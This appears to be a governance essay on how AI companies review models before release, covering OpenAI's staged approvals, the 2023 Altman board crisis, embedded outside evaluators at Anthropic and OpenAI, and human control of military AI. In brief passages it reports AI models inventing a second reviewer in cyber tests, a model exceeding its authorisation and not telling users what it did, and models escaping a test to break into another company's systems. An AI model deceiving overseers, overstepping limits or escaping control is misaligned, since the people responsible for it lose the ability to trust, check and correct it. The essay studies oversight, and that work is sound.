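A model's willingness to deceive, at least, can also be tested before release. After an agent invented a second reviewer during cyber tests, the UK AI Security Institute built a simulation of the situation. Levy and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, showed a similar tendency in the simulation. OpenAI may still change its position on persuasion, since The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework.

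### Review before each stage of release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages that a model now goes through: research in sandboxes, then use by employees, then release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The company also asks for safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough.

At the middle stage, a model awaiting approval may already be helping the people who will approve it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of the same document, notes that employees can give a model at this stage access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. The model could summarise its own test results or draft part of its own safety case without anyone intending a conflict of interest. Separation of duties would suggest keeping a model, and perhaps closely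 related models, out of any work on its review.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is good evidence that OpenAI's review is more than a formality. But the leadership seems to have accepted the decision, so the case doesn't show what would happen if the chief executive wanted a release that the reviewers opposed.

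OpenAI's safety committees have unequal formal powers. The *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 lets the company's leadership accept or reject recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The November document mentions only that the group "may" review decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient. Above it is the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation that controls OpenAI, which Delaware's attorney general said in 2025 would have the authority to halt a release. To use that authority effectively, the committee would have to learn that something is wrong and then uphold its refusal despite the reaction, both of which OpenAI's earlier board had trouble doing.

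### The board that dismissed its chief executive

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman. Five days later the company announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

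One of the three, Helen Toner, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied. She said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and another of the four, testified in 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of the memo's evidence came from one executive, Mira Murati. Sutskever also said the process had been rushed and the board was inexperienced.

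Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. The new directors, relying on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, also rejected the suggestion that worries about safety had led to the dismissal. The firm's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the board's reasons for dismissing him did not include product safety or the pace of development. They concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They also found that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

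The review is better evidence than either side's recollections, but not by as much as its size suggests, because the board that commissioned it was formed in the settlement that brought Altman back, and it published only a summary. The finding about safety also doesn't fully answer Toner, because directors who can't trust what a chief executive tells them can't oversee safety, even if no particular product worries them.

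Bargaining power explains most of the reversal. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to profit from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors would have faced losing the company's staff whether or not anyone had convinced them they were wrong. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another departing director, publicly stood by the removal in 2024, which would be odd if they had been persuaded it was wrong. Sutskever's case is less clear, because he said he regretted his part in the removal and signed the employees' letter three days after it.

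Persuasion probably mattered more before the vote and among the staff. If the directors' account is right, Altman had influenced the board for years by choosing what it heard. After the vote, the directors explained very little to the staff, so nearly everything the staff heard favoured Altman.

The board had the formal power to refuse, but the people it depended on could make refusal ruinous. It also acted secretly and hastily, partly because Sutskever feared how Altman would respond to a warning. A board in that position would do better to have outside investigators establish the facts before it needs them to justify a dismissal. It should also decide in advance who would run the company and what it could tell the staff.

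### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can give a board and the public facts that the chief executive did not choose. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's terms, which differ between METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and SecureBio, which works on biological threats.

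Two of the evaluators at OpenAI describe the terms in their own announcements, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The blogger thezvi quotes more of Apollo's conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with tools like those of the company's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrow redactions, no veto |
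| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and records | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models used only inside the company |

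OpenAI also has agreements with METR, which will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and with Goodfire, which examines the inner workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an outside check.

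Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said OpenAI had fallen far short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to the company's Slack, and Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an employee with doubts about a superior would have to reveal them to the company first. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

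Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company under review withhold confirmation of what its own employees say, so the option of independent proof is essential. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

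METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check, and argued that the details could show competitors how to go faster. In the same statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said the study was separate from the new programme of embedded evaluators.

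McCandlish's reason is serious, since faster competitors could increase the danger METR was studying. Still, readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. METR did publicly disagree with Anthropic on one important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

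Evaluators also need time. After OpenAI models escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, three outside researchers investigated. They got six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose publisher is suing OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. Such evaluators may be relying on a system like the one they are investigating. Checking a random sample of the agents' conclusions against the original records would show how often the agents were wrong.

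A problem reported after a release can't stop it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but it should apply only to the public. Whoever approves the release should see the finding at once.

The embedded evaluators inform and publish, but the companies still decide what to release. Transluce's agreement partly addresses this, because its complete, unredacted findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which should then have both separate information and the power to halt a release. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI approves which of its staff take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

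### Human control of military decisions

The American and Chinese presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. In its account of the talks, China called for keeping AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

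Even a written promise of human involvement would not settle what the human knows or whether they can refuse. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He doubted that a real attack would begin with so few missiles, and ground radar, a separate system, had not confirmed them. An officer today might receive the satellite warning, the radar data and the advice on what to do from the same AI. Keeping that officer in the decision would satisfy Bessent's version of the agreement, but the officer would have much less independent information than Petrov had.
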